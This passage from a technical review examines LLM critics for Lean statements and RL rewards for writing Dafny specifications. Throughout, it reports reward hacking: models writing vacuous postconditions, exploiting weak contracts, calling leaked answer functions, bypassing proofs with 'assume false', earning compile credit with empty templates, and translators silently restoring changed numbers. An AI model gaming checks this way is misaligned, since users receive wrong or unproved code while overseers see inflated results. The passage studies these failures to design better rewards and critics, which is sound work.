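In Peng and colleagues' full system, a generator writes a Lean statement and the compiler checks it. If it compiles, the critic compares it with the problem. A rejection at either step leads to a new attempt. The researchers ran three versions on 50 competition problems and checked the results by hand:

| Version | Correct statements |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 38% |
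| Retry until the statement compiles | 54% |
| Retry until it compiles and the critic accepts it | 84% |

The critic contributed more than the compiler. However, the 84% is probably a share of accepted statements, not of all problems. In a separate sample of 500 problems, the system found an acceptable statement for 12.6% on the first attempt, 34.0% within ten attempts and 52.8% within 200. It produced nothing for the rest.

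Peng and colleagues used the system to build a collection of 285,957 Lean statements, with a stronger critic as a final filter. When people checked samples from the different sources, the share of correct statements ranged from 69% to 100%. The share was 73% for the source that supplied 70% of the collection, so more than a quarter of that source's statements seem to be wrong, although all of them passed the compiler and two critics.

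### How many accepted statements are faithful

A critic's error rates are not enough to predict such figures, because the result also depends on the generator. Let p be the share of candidates that are faithful, t the share of faithful candidates that the critic accepts, and a its false-accept rate. The faithful share of the accepted candidates is

```
p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·a)
```

The numbers in the following examples are illustrative, though t = 90% and a = 20% are close to the results for the trained Qwen3-32B. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, of which 600 are faithful. The critic accepts 540 of the faithful candidates (t = 90%) and 80 of the other 400 (a = 20%). Of the 620 accepted, 87.1% are faithful.

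If only 100 of the 1,000 candidates are faithful, as may happen on hard problems, the same critic accepts 90 faithful candidates and 180 unfaithful ones, so only 33.3% of the accepted statements are faithful. The critic's error rates are the same as before, but many more of the candidates are unfaithful.

Graduate mathematics can be this hard for a small generator. When Patel and colleagues ran the formalizer Kimina 7B on textbook statements, the larger CriticLean model accepted only 8.4% of the translations that compiled. Its false-accept rate, the share of wrong translations it accepted, cannot have been 20%, since it accepted fewer than 20% of all the translations. But even a 5% rate could mean that most acceptances were wrong. If the critic had that rate and accepted 90% of the faithful translations, then about 4% of the translations were faithful and only 43% of the acceptances were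 right.

Retrying until the critic accepts a candidate gives more statements but does not make them more reliable. In the first example, the critic rejects 380 candidates. If a new attempt at each of these problems is again faithful 60% of the time, the critic accepts about 236 of the new candidates, and 87.1% of those are faithful, the same share as before.

In practice, problems differ in difficulty, so retrying makes the accepted statements less reliable. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on 500 easy problems and 30% of the time on 500 hard ones. The average is still 60%, and the first round still yields 540 faithful statements among the 620 accepted. But 295 of the 380 rejected candidates are for hard problems, where the next accepted statement is more likely to be wrong. If the system continues until it has a statement for every problem, the faithful share falls from 87.1%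 to 81.7%. Reporting the number of attempts with each statement would help, because a statement accepted on the 150th attempt deserves less trust than one accepted on the first.

### When the generator is better than the critic

A strong generator reverses the problem. Its accepted statements are nearly all faithful, but most of its rejected ones may be faithful too. *Beyond Compilation* gives the corresponding formula for rejections. If a share e of the candidates is wrong, and the critic accepts a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones, the share of rejections that are real errors is

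```
e·(1 − m) / (e·(1 − m) + (1 − e)·f)
```

If a critic model accepts 10% of wrong candidates (m) and rejects 10% of correct ones (f), then 79% of the candidates it rejects are actually wrong when 30% of all candidates are wrong. That share falls to 8% when only 1% of all candidates are wrong.

GPT-5.2 judged translations of 227 university-level statements by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 translations that had compiled. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the rejections, and they found only four translation errors. They attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to defective textbook statements and seven to one or the other. GPT-5.2 often rejected correct but unusual ways of writing a statement in Lean. It once gave grades of 10 and 2 to two essentially identical translations.

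Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own translations, so its judgments should be treated with caution. But some of the evidence does not depend on a reviewer. Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent even though the two translations in each pair had received different grades. For six of the seven older systems in the study, by contrast, the review confirmed 78–100% of the rejections as real errors.

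A loop that rewrites every rejected statement may therefore often replace good ones, and each rewrite can introduce an error. When the generator is stronger than the critic, it may be better to require the critic to identify a specific discrepancy and let the generator dispute it. If the generator does rewrite the statement, a Lean proof can sometimes show that the new version is equivalent to the old one.

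### One model as writer and critic

During use, Chen and colleagues' own system, ReForm, has a single model write a Lean statement, criticize it and write a new version, all in one continuous output. The model stops when it finds no remaining fault.

If training rewarded only the final statement, the critiques could turn into empty approval. Chen and colleagues therefore reward each critique separately. A critique scores 1 if another model, Qwen3-235B, judges it accurate, and 0 if it reports a nonexistent error, misses a real one, or declares the statement faithful too early. The final statement scores 1 if it compiles and the smaller CriticLean model judges it faithful.

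The training algorithm then works backwards from the end. The value of a round is the reward for its critique plus a discounted share of the value of what follows, limited to the range of a single reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is

```
G_t = min(1, r_t + γ·G_(t+1))
```

where r_t is the reward for the critique in round t and γ is the discount factor. With an illustrative γ of 0.9, the last round before the final statement has these values:

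| | Final statement right | Final statement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critique accurate | 1 | 1 |
| Critique inaccurate | 0.9 | 0 |

The reward for honest criticism therefore matters most when the final statement is wrong, because an accurate critique then gets full credit even though the model failed to repair the error. When the final statement is right, an inaccurate critique lowers the reward only slightly.

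Chen and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter version with reduced versions. The figures are the shares of statements that compiled and that Qwen3-235B judged faithful:

| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier formalizer of this size | 81.1% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 26.7% |
| One pass, same training data as ReForm | 82.7% | 59.1% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
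| Several rounds, no reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 62.3% | 49.4% | 30.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for critiques | 87.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% |
| Full version | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% | 46.7% |

The full version did better than the single pass on every benchmark, especially the harder ones. The reward for critiques made no difference on miniF2F or ProofNet. It added five points on PutnamBench and seven on AIME 2025, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so seven points is two problems. The model's average output also grew from about 2,300 to 4,800 tokens during reinforcement learning, so some of the gain required more computation.

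The two models that scored ReForm's results had also supplied rewards during its training, so the scores could be too high if ReForm had learned to satisfy these particular judges. This does not seem to have happened on miniF2F and ProofNet, where human experts judged 86.1% and 69.4% of ReForm's statements correct, close to the 87.7% and 65.6% that Qwen3-235B judged correct.

The judges disagreed more on the other two benchmarks, which had no human check. On AIME 2025, ReForm's lead over the earlier formalizer was 20 points with Qwen3-235B as the judge and 33 with CriticLean, which had supplied the reward for final statements. On PutnamBench, the leads were 14 and 19 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that CriticLean may detect more on complex problems, but the same pattern would appear if ReForm had learned what CriticLean tends to accept.

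### Changing one number

A model can also misread a request because it resembles a familiar one. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this by changing a single number in a problem. Seven translators received the problem with a written proof and had to translate both into Lean. The researchers then checked whether the Lean statement contained the new number or the original one. The table shows the share of statements with the new number, excluding those where neither could be found.

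| Translator | miniF2F | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBridge | 78.6% | 57.4% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion parameters | 75.0% | 49.1% |
| ProofFlow | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8% | 14.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best translator overall when the researchers only reworded the problems or left them unchanged, but when they changed a number, it usually restored the original. It may have memorized the problem or inferred the correct number. Restoring the number is defensible in this test because a changed number often makes a theorem false, the prompt required a proof that compiles, and the written proof still contained the original number. But a user who wanted the new number would get a proof of a different theorem, without a warning.

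When the researchers changed a number in the written proof instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the change in only 4–6% of the cases where one of the two numbers appeared. A system that uses Lean to find mistakes in human proofs would be unreliable with such a translator, because the translator might correct the mistakes before Lean could detect them.

The experiment tested translators, but it gives some indirect evidence about critics. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each Lean statement with the text that the translator had received. On miniF2F, it accepted 82% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's statements for the original problems, but only 28% for versions with a changed number. The judge therefore seems to have detected most cases where the translator restored the original number, even though both models belong to the same family. Comparing two finished texts is easier than translating one, but a judge still missed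 DeepSeek-R1's altered premise in the Olympic problem.

A simple program can list the numbers that appear in only one of the two texts. The critic would still have to examine the list, because 6.5 in the problem may correctly appear as 13/2 in Lean.

### Second critics and shared errors

A second critic helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the first illustrative example, one critic accepted 540 faithful and 80 unfaithful candidates. Suppose the system sends these to a second critic with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first critic's, it accepts 486 of the faithful candidates and 16 of the unfaithful ones. This raises the faithful share from 87.1% to 96.8%, but rejects another 54 faithful statements. If its errors are identical to the first critic's, it accepts all 620 again and the faithful share stays at 87.1%.

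Real critics share some of their errors. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations from several systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of them. The overlap alone does not prove shared errors, since Gemini was the more lenient judge and most of the translations were probably faithful. A smaller sample of 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted is more informative, because an expert also scored them. Gemini had rejected two, and the expert found errors in three of the other 70. Gemini therefore missed at least three of at most five errors, while an independent critic with a 20% false-accept rate would be expected to miss one of five. The sample is tiny, but the researchers also cite two studies from 2025 that found correlated errors in different language models.

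How a system combines the verdicts also matters. The researchers tested their review, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and people had labelled. By majority, the labellers judged 57 unfaithful and 12 faithful.

| Rule | Unfaithful translations found | Faithful translations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 46 of 57 | 4 of 12 |
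| Both review, GPT-6.1 Sol decides if they disagree on an error | 47 of 57 | 4 of 12 |
| An objection from either counts | 54 of 57 | 7 of 12 |

The second reviewer added almost nothing when GPT-6.1 Sol made the final decision, because GPT-6.1 Sol kept its own verdict in nearly every dispute. Counting every objection caught seven more errors, so the two models did catch different errors. This favours a rule like Theo's, which rejects a statement for a single confirmed error. The labels are uncertain, however, because Lean later showed that at least two of the "faithful" translations flagged by the reviewers were wrong.

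A critic from the same family as the generator may also favour the generator's work. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks in that report came from Epoch's own research, not from formal specification.

The results for GPT-5.2 fit such a preference but do not establish it. GPT-5.2 rejected seven of its own 54 translations that compiled, or 13%, about the same share as for the newer models' translations. At most two of those seven had no real translation error, compared with 50 of the 54 it rejected from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 thus rarely rejected its own faithful translations. But only about a quarter of its translations compiled, and these may have been easier to judge.

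A generator rewarded for every accepted statement may learn which errors the critic overlooks, making the critic less reliable even though it has not changed. Suppose this raises the first critic's false-accept rate to 50%, while the generator still writes 600 faithful candidates in 1,000. The critic then accepts 540 faithful and 200 unfaithful candidates, and the faithful share of accepted candidates falls from 87.1% to 73.0%. But the acceptance rate rises from 62% to 74%, so the training curve would show an improvement.

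Only a check that was not used in training can reveal this. One such check is human review, which Chen and colleagues used for ReForm's statements on two benchmarks. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) provides another, which tests the meaning of Lean statements with additional theorems that Lean checks. It keeps those theorems hidden so that developers cannot optimize a generator against them.

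## Training a model to write specifications

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and the easiest score to obtain for a specification is a program verifier's verdict. In a common version of the task, the model receives a finished program and has to write its preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The verifier then tries to prove that the program meets them. This penalizes specifications that are false of the program, but not those that are too weak.

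A correct program for the maximum task meets all four candidate postconditions from the first section: (a) "true", (b) the result is at least every element, (c) the result is an element, and (d) both (b) and (c). If acceptance scores 1 and rejection 0, "true" therefore ranks as high as the right answer. During training it can even come out ahead, because (a) needs no invariant about the result, while (d) needs two and fails if either is missing. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at this task:

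| Attempts | Score | Score minus average, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Four write (a) | 1 | +0.58 |
| Two write (d) with both invariants | 1 | +0.58 |
| Two write (d) but omit an invariant | 0 | −1.73 |

Attempts with (a) average +0.58 and those with (d) average −0.58, so the update favours "true" over the correct specification. Tan's models exploited weak specifications they were given, but here the model can write the weak specification itself.

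### Comparing with a reference

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed this drift. (Re:Form is unrelated to ReForm, Chen and colleagues' system for writing Lean statements.) They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on Dafny programs, most of them translated from Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written a reference specification for each program, and Dafny had verified it. After a short phase of imitating examples, the models received one reward if their output compiled and another if Dafny accepted it.

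The models began leaving out clauses that were hard to prove and writing clauses that are true of any program. For code that sets up a nine-cell board, one specification had fifteen postconditions, including 500 ≤ 5000 and "abc" = "abc", and none of them mentioned the board. Others had the form "A or true".

Yan and colleagues therefore added a third reward, for specifications at least as strong as the reference. If P stands for a precondition and Q for a postcondition, Dafny has to prove two implications:

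```
P_reference ⇒ P_generated
P_reference ⇒ (Q_generated ⇒ Q_reference)
```

The first means that the new precondition must allow every input the reference allows. A precondition of "false" fails, and so does one that allows only single-element lists. The second means that, for those inputs, any output that satisfies the new postcondition must also satisfy the reference's. With (d) as the reference, (a), (b) and (c) all fail, because for [3, 7, 5] they accept the outputs 0, 8 and 3, respectively.

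The implication test excludes specifications weaker than the reference, but verification is still needed to exclude those that are too strict for the program. For example, a postcondition of "false" implies every other postcondition, so it passes the implication test, although no program that returns a result can meet it.

Yan and colleagues evaluated the models on 512 programs held out of training. In each cell, the first figure is the share of specifications that Dafny accepted, and the second is the share that were also at least as strong as the reference.

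| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | Compilation and verification rewards | Implication reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6% / 18.0% | 92.8% / 20.7% | 65.8% / 30.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 41.6% / 22.1% | 86.0% / 27.0% | 72.4% / 40.4% |
| 3 billion | 48.0% / 26.6% | 85.2% / 30.7% | 75.0% / 44.7% |
| 7 billion | 53.3% / 27.9% | 89.1% / 30.7% | 78.1% / 49.8% |
| 14 billion | 62.9% / 34.2% | 92.6% / 37.3% | 85.9% / 55.3% |

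The smallest model had the highest acceptance rate in the table, 92.8%, but only 22% of its accepted specifications were as strong as the reference, down from 54% before reinforcement learning. The implication reward lowered acceptance at every model size but raised the share of strong specifications by 9 to 19 percentage points, so choosing models by acceptance rate alone would have favored those that wrote weaker specifications.

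Part of the gain in strength is improvement on the same test used in training. The models also improved on 300 harder programs in which several functions call one another. On these, the 14-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate rose from 8.3% to 14.0%, and its share of strong specifications rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

One of the published examples suggests that the implication test can itself be too lenient. The program looks for the letter "p" in a square grid. The reference assumes that there is a "p" and requires the result to be the position of one. Without the implication reward, a model required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the grid's width. With the reward, it wrote two clauses:

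- If both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no "p".
- If neither coordinate is −1, the position is inside the grid and contains a "p".

Yan and colleagues describe this version as strictly stronger because it also covers grids without a "p". But as printed, neither of its clauses covers the case where only one coordinate is −1, so it accepts the result (−1, 0), which the reference forbids. A possible explanation for the discrepancy is that the test inserts the comparison into the program, where Dafny may be able to use facts about the code that the specification omits.

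### Rewarding each wrong output rejected

The implication reward is all or nothing. *SpecRL* replaces it with a graded reward based on the kind of negative test described earlier for evaluation. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. The programs are deterministic, so an accurate specification should reject any output other than the observed one.

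An attempt scores 0.05 if it contains usable Dafny code, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if Dafny verifies it. A verified attempt also scores 0.50 times the share of wrong outputs that its specification rejects.

In *SpecRL*'s example, a program returns the maximum of a list of natural numbers, or −1 if the list is empty. The four negative tests pair the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with 14 (the sum), 100 and 3, and the empty list with 99. The table shows all three rewards for the candidates, assuming each comes with the invariants it needs. Candidates (a) to (d) have the precondition that the list is not empty, so they accept any result for the empty list.

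| Specification | Verified | Implies (d) | Wrong outputs rejected | *SpecRL* reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) true | yes | no | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| (b) at least every element | yes | no | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| (c) an element | yes | no | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| (d) both (b) and (c) | yes | yes | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| (d), and −1 for an empty list | yes | yes | 4 of 4 | 1 |

Candidate (a) would score 0.50 for being verified, but a separate rule sets its score to 0. The other scores rise as the specification becomes more precise, even after the implication test stops distinguishing between candidates.

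*SpecRL* gives a longer example, a method that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires only that a matching item exists if the answer is "yes", so "no" is always acceptable. A model trained with the implication reward added that the answer must be "yes" if the first item matches. This specification was stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, so the model could earn nothing more by covering the other positions. The model trained with *SpecRL* required the answer to be "yes" exactly when a match exists. Of eight wrong outputs, the reference rejected two, the implication-reward model's specification rejected five, and the *SpecRL* model's specification rejected all eight.

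For a broader comparison, the researchers trained models with each reward from the same starting point and tested them on 232 long programs, most with several methods. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, with one attempt per program:

| | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
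| Implication reward | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| *SpecRL* | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

*SpecRL* did better even on the measure that the other reward was designed to improve. It also increased the number of verified programs. Stricter specifications are harder to prove, but they can make it possible to verify a method's callers, because Dafny checks callers against the method's contract alone. For example, a caller that needs the maximum to be an element of the list can be verified with (c) or (d) but not with (b).

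Removing parts of the reward showed that the tests and the verifier are both necessary. With the full reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 22.2% of wrong outputs, and 4.4% of programs passed verification. Without the tests, the share of wrong outputs rejected fell to 19.1%, and fewer programs passed verification. Without the reward for verification, the share rejected rose to 29.4%, but the verification rate fell below 1.7%, its level before reinforcement learning. The extreme case is again a postcondition of "false", which rejects every output, right or wrong.

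The 7-billion-parameter model also compared well with much larger general models that received the same prompt:

| Model | Verified, one attempt | Wrong outputs rejected, one attempt | Verified, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpecRL*, 7 billion parameters | 10.4% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.1% | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 9.7% | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.0% | 13.5% | 15.1% |

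GPT-5.1 was still better at producing output that Dafny accepted, especially with several attempts. All three general models are about a year old or more. None of the four models was reliable, since roughly nine in ten first attempts failed.

*AuXSpec* reports a newer comparison on a different task, where the model starts from an English description instead of a program. Its 27-billion-parameter model wrote an acceptable Lean specification on the first attempt for 65.7% of 300 problems, up from 18.7% before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5, the best general model in the test, did so for 57.7%. The test used largely the same success criteria as the training reward, which favours the trained model, but that model also beat Claude Opus 5 by about seven points on VERINA.

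### Scoring shortcuts below honest failures

*SpecRL* gives no reward at all, not even for compiling, to an attempt that does any of three things:

- **It contains an `assume` statement**, which can make anything provable.
- **It changes the program.** If the body became "return 0", the postcondition "the result is 0" would be easy to prove and would reject almost every wrong output.
- **It contains a vacuous clause**, such as a postcondition of "true" or a precondition of "false".

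Without the last rule, "true" would earn 0.50, while (d) with a missing invariant would earn only 0.20 for compiling. A model that often fails to find invariants would earn more by writing trivial specifications, and might then take a long time to return to meaningful ones.

A rule that looks only for the words "ensures true" would miss 500 ≤ 5000. A more general test is to have the verifier try to prove the postcondition for an arbitrary result, without the program. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition doesn't constrain what the program returns. This test would catch 500 ≤ 5000 and "A or true", but not (b) or (c), which are weak but still constrain the result.

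*AuXSpec* needs more rules because its prompt includes test cases, so the model can write its answer to suit them. Its reward for a specification ranges from 0 to 1:

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Treats the tested inputs as special cases | 0 |
| Writes a precondition that excludes a tested value | 0 |
| Returns a faulty specification unchanged when asked to repair it | 0 |
| Alters a given test case | 0.1 |
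| Includes too few tests that use the specification | 0.1 |
| Replaces the condition with an algorithm for computing the answer | 0.1 |
| Fails a test honestly | 0.2 |

A specification can itself be an algorithm, such as "the result equals what this loop returns". It rejects every wrong output if the loop is correct, but a proof that a program meets it only shows that two programs agree, and both may contain the same mistake. About 8% of the specifications written during *AuXSpec*'s training were of this kind, while fewer than 0.2% copied the test cases or handled them as special cases.

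The exact values matter because training compares each attempt with a group of others at the same task. Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts fail a test and score 0.2, and the other four restate an algorithm. If those four scored 0.3, they would be above the average of 0.225, and training would make such answers more probable. If they scored 0.1, they would be below the average of 0.175, and training would make them less probable. The researchers recalculated the scores of real training attempts and found the same pattern. With a score of 0.3, training would have encouraged restated algorithms whenever no attempt in the group fully succeeded, which happened in 37% of the 27-billion-parameter model's groups.

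Two reviewers later examined 100 of the trained models' specifications that had passed the tests and the language-model judges, and confirmed 90. The errors in the other 10 were all in the precondition, so the rule against excluding tested values was not enough to make preconditions reliable.

### Training the critic too

References and test suites stay the same while the generator changes, so a generator may learn what they overlook. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a critic alongside the generator to keep finding new faults. The method is a game with three participants:

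1. The generator writes several answers to a request.
2. For each answer, the critic names one specific flaw that it considers likely to be real.
3. An external validator determines whether the answer has that flaw.
4. If it does, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator scores 1 and the critic 0.

The training step then makes the better-scoring answers and criticisms more probable. The aim is an answer that meets every requirement, but a request may have too many requirements to list, let alone check. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to request s meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. An answer is fully correct if the smallest of these values is 1, so the game can be written as

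```
max over generators  min over critics  average of R(s, a, c)
```

A critic sometimes misses a violated requirement, so an answer can satisfy the requirement the critic names and still be incorrect. If the critic always named a violated requirement when there was one, checking that single requirement would be enough.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on factual text and ordinary code, not on formal specifications. For text, the models wrote short biographies, and the validator looked up the disputed claim in Wikipedia. It first checked that the claim really appeared in the sentence the critic had cited, because otherwise the critic could win by inventing a false claim. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

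| Training method | Share of facts correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | none |
| Reward model that scores the whole text | 72.3% | none |
| Check every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 88.9% | 76,800 |

For code, the critic proposed an input on which it expected the program to fail. The validator ran the program and a reference solution on that input and compared their outputs. The gains were smaller, with the average score on several benchmarks rising from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran every available test scored 55.9, even though it trained on about 22,000 problems and RLAC trained on only 2,000.

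The experiments with a frozen critic, one that received no training, are more relevant to specifications. When the smaller Qwen3-4B wrote biographies, 82.5% of its facts were correct with the frozen critic and 81.7% with the trained one. But the average number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8 with the frozen critic, while it rose to 21.6 with the trained one. With the frozen critic, the generator made fewer mistakes partly by stating fewer facts, much as a specification writer avoids failed proofs by writing "true".

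On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The validator mattered even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%.

### What could validate an objection to a specification?

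A critic might object that candidate (b) accepts 8 as the maximum of [3, 7, 5]. A validator then has to decide whether (b) accepts 8 and whether 8 is wrong. A short program can decide the first, but the second requires an independent source of correct answers.

If a trusted program for the task exists, the validator can run it, get 7 and uphold the objection. This is the kind of test *SpecRL* uses, with the wrong output chosen during training. As with the two-way proof, comparing outputs is not enough if a task has several correct answers. The critic could also propose a bug in the program and claim that the specification would accept the buggy version, as in *POSTCONDBENCH*'s tests. That paper calls its bug-based score an "operational proxy" for how much behaviour the postconditions cover.

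Mathematical statements usually have no program to run, but Lean can sometimes check part of a critic's objection. In the earlier example about sets of matrices, a critic could name the set that contains only the zero matrix, and Lean could confirm that this set is a counterexample to the translation. Since the textbook's statement is true, the translation must be wrong. This method does not help with a translation that is true but weaker than the original.

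In the remaining cases, a language model or a person has to decide whether the flaw is real. Using a language model reintroduces the problem of false accepts described in the previous section, although judging one concrete claim is probably easier than judging a whole specification. If the request itself is ambiguous, as with removing duplicates from a list, only the user can decide.

The critic would also need to be able to object that a specification is too strict, by naming a correct output that the specification rejects. If the critic could only name wrong outputs that the specification accepts, the generator could win every round with the postcondition "false", which rejects every output.

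### What each reward requires

| | Re:Form | *SpecRL* | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | a program and a reference specification | a deterministic program and a set of wrong outputs | a validator for any flaw the critic may name |
| Gives full reward for | a verified specification at least as strong as the reference | a verified specification that rejects every wrong output in the set | an answer without the flaw the critic named |
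| Remaining loophole | whatever the reference leaves out | whatever the tests leave out | flaws the critic misses, and the validator's errors |

A reference specification is convenient if a good one exists, but a model wrote the references in *Re:Form*, and a weak reference lowers the standard for any model trained on it. Tests are cheap to make, and *SpecRL* spent about $250 to build 58,256 of them for 5,002 programs. However, *SpecRL* can test only specifications that a computer can evaluate, which excluded 17% of the otherwise suitable programs in its main collection. A weak specification can also earn the full reward, because each program has only about 12 tests.

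Like the two-way proof, *Re:Form* and *SpecRL* treat the program as correct, so they can reward a specification that matches a faulty program. *AuXSpec* reduces this risk because its model works from the English description and its tests come from separate solutions. A faulty specification then earns the full reward only if the tests and judges miss its error.

A combination of *SpecRL* and RLAC could have a trained critic propose new wrong outputs while the generator learns, and use the program to validate them. *SpecRL* already does something similar before training. GPT-5.1 describes wrong behaviour that the existing tests might miss, so that the system can add tests for it. The tests then stay fixed for all 20 passes through the training data. Neither paper checks whether updating the tests during training would produce better specifications.

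## Training a model against a fixed specification

If the specification is fixed before training starts, a model cannot raise its reward by writing "true" as the postcondition, as the models in the previous section did. It receives a contract and has to write a program that meets it, along with the loop invariants and other hints that the verifier needs. It can still earn the reward in two ways without doing the task.

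One is to exploit a weak specification, such as candidate (b), which accepts the maximum plus 1. The other is to return a file that no longer proves the given contract. Even with the correct contract (d), a model can delete the `ensures` line that it cannot prove, add a precondition that the list has only one element, or write this body:

```
{
  assume false;
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny then accepts both postconditions although the method returns 0. A program can detect all three edits by comparing the submitted file with the original and searching for constructs such as `assume`. This check cannot detect a model exploiting (b), because the model has not changed the contract and its proof is valid.

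### A reward that rose for the wrong reasons

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B on 618 programming tasks in Dafny and held out another 265. Each task consisted of an English description, a contract and an empty method. An attempt scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The scoring program also gave 0 to any attempt that changed the original preconditions or postconditions, assumed "false" or switched verification off.

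The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. By the end of the run it had fallen to 53.9%, while the reward on the training tasks had reached 75.2%, which suggests overfitting.

To find out what the model had learned, Tan read its outputs for five held-out tasks, which the training software had logged at every checkpoint. Three patterns stood out:

| Pattern | What the model did | Result for the user |
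|---|---|---|
| Weak postcondition | returned 0 where the contract required only a result of at least 0 | wrong answer |
| Leaked answer | called a function in the task file that already computed the answer | right answer |
| Credit for compiling | returned a short template that compiled but did not verify | no proof |

In the example of a leaked answer, the task was to compute the remaining area of a farm. The file defined a function for this area, a·b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's value. The model wrote a program that called the function. The program is correct, but the exercise is flawed because it rewards the model without requiring it to work out the formula.

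Two measurements from the logs were earlier signs of the problem. The amount of code the model added to each file fell sharply early in training, and its outputs for each task became nearly identical from one checkpoint to the next. A model learning to write loops and invariants should produce longer and more varied code. But a short program can also be right, so Tan still had to compare the contracts with the English descriptions. Tan concludes that the reward overstated the model's progress, although five tasks are too few to show by how much.

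Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty. About half (1,149) were faithful enough, leaked little and were not trivial. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first run met these criteria. When the same kind of training was run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%.

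The filtered tasks were harder to exploit, but they also gave the model less to learn from. A group of attempts at the same task teaches it nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each of K attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

```
1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K
```

With eight attempts, this is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, but only 8% for one it solves 1% of the time.

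In a third run, Tan switched to a model with 30 billion parameters, allowed four attempts per task, and included Dafny's error messages from each failed attempt in the next prompt. The reward was 1 for a success on the first attempt and 0.42 for a success on the fourth, with a penalty of 0.5 for changing the contract or bypassing verification. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

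In his summary, Tan compares this 31.1% with the earlier run's 9.7%, but warns that the comparison is confounded. The model, the reward and the training software had all changed, and the lower figure is an average reward after a single attempt. Learning to use the error messages explains little of the gain, since 87 of the 90 successes in the logs for held-out tasks came on the first attempt. When a first attempt failed during training, the model then submitted empty or nearly empty code about half the time.

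### Partial credit for a proof

When nearly every attempt fails, a model needs some credit for getting closer. Tan's credit of 0.1 for compiling was meant to provide this, but a model can keep earning it with templates that compile and prove nothing. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases partial credit on the proof obligations instead.

The models train on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program with its contract and has to restore the missing invariants and other proof hints. In code generation, it has to write the program as well. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, execute its program or submit a version for scoring, and its best submission counts.

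The obligations fall into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called methods, safety (such as staying inside an array), loop invariants and termination. Before the model starts, the system counts how many obligations of each category the incomplete program leaves open. Let N_c be this count for category c, e_c the number of failures that the verifier reports in the submission, and w_c a weight. The obligation ratio Ω is then

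```
r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c
Ω   = Σ w_c · r_c / Σ w_c        (over categories with N_c > 0)
```

In code generation, postconditions have the largest weight, 1, and invariants have a weight of 0.25. In annotation repair, where the code is already correct, invariants have a weight of 1 and postconditions 0.5.

The counts have to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a model could increase its reward by adding easy obligations to its own file. For example, ten invariants that are just "true" would count as ten proved obligations.

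Annotation repair has a further safeguard, which Ma and colleagues call hidden probes. The system takes each invariant or other hint from a reference proof that the model never sees, inserts it into the submission as an assertion, and runs the verifier to check whether it follows from the model's own invariants. For the maximum task, one probe would be that r is at least as large as every element read so far. If the model's only invariant is that the position k stays within the list, the probe fails.

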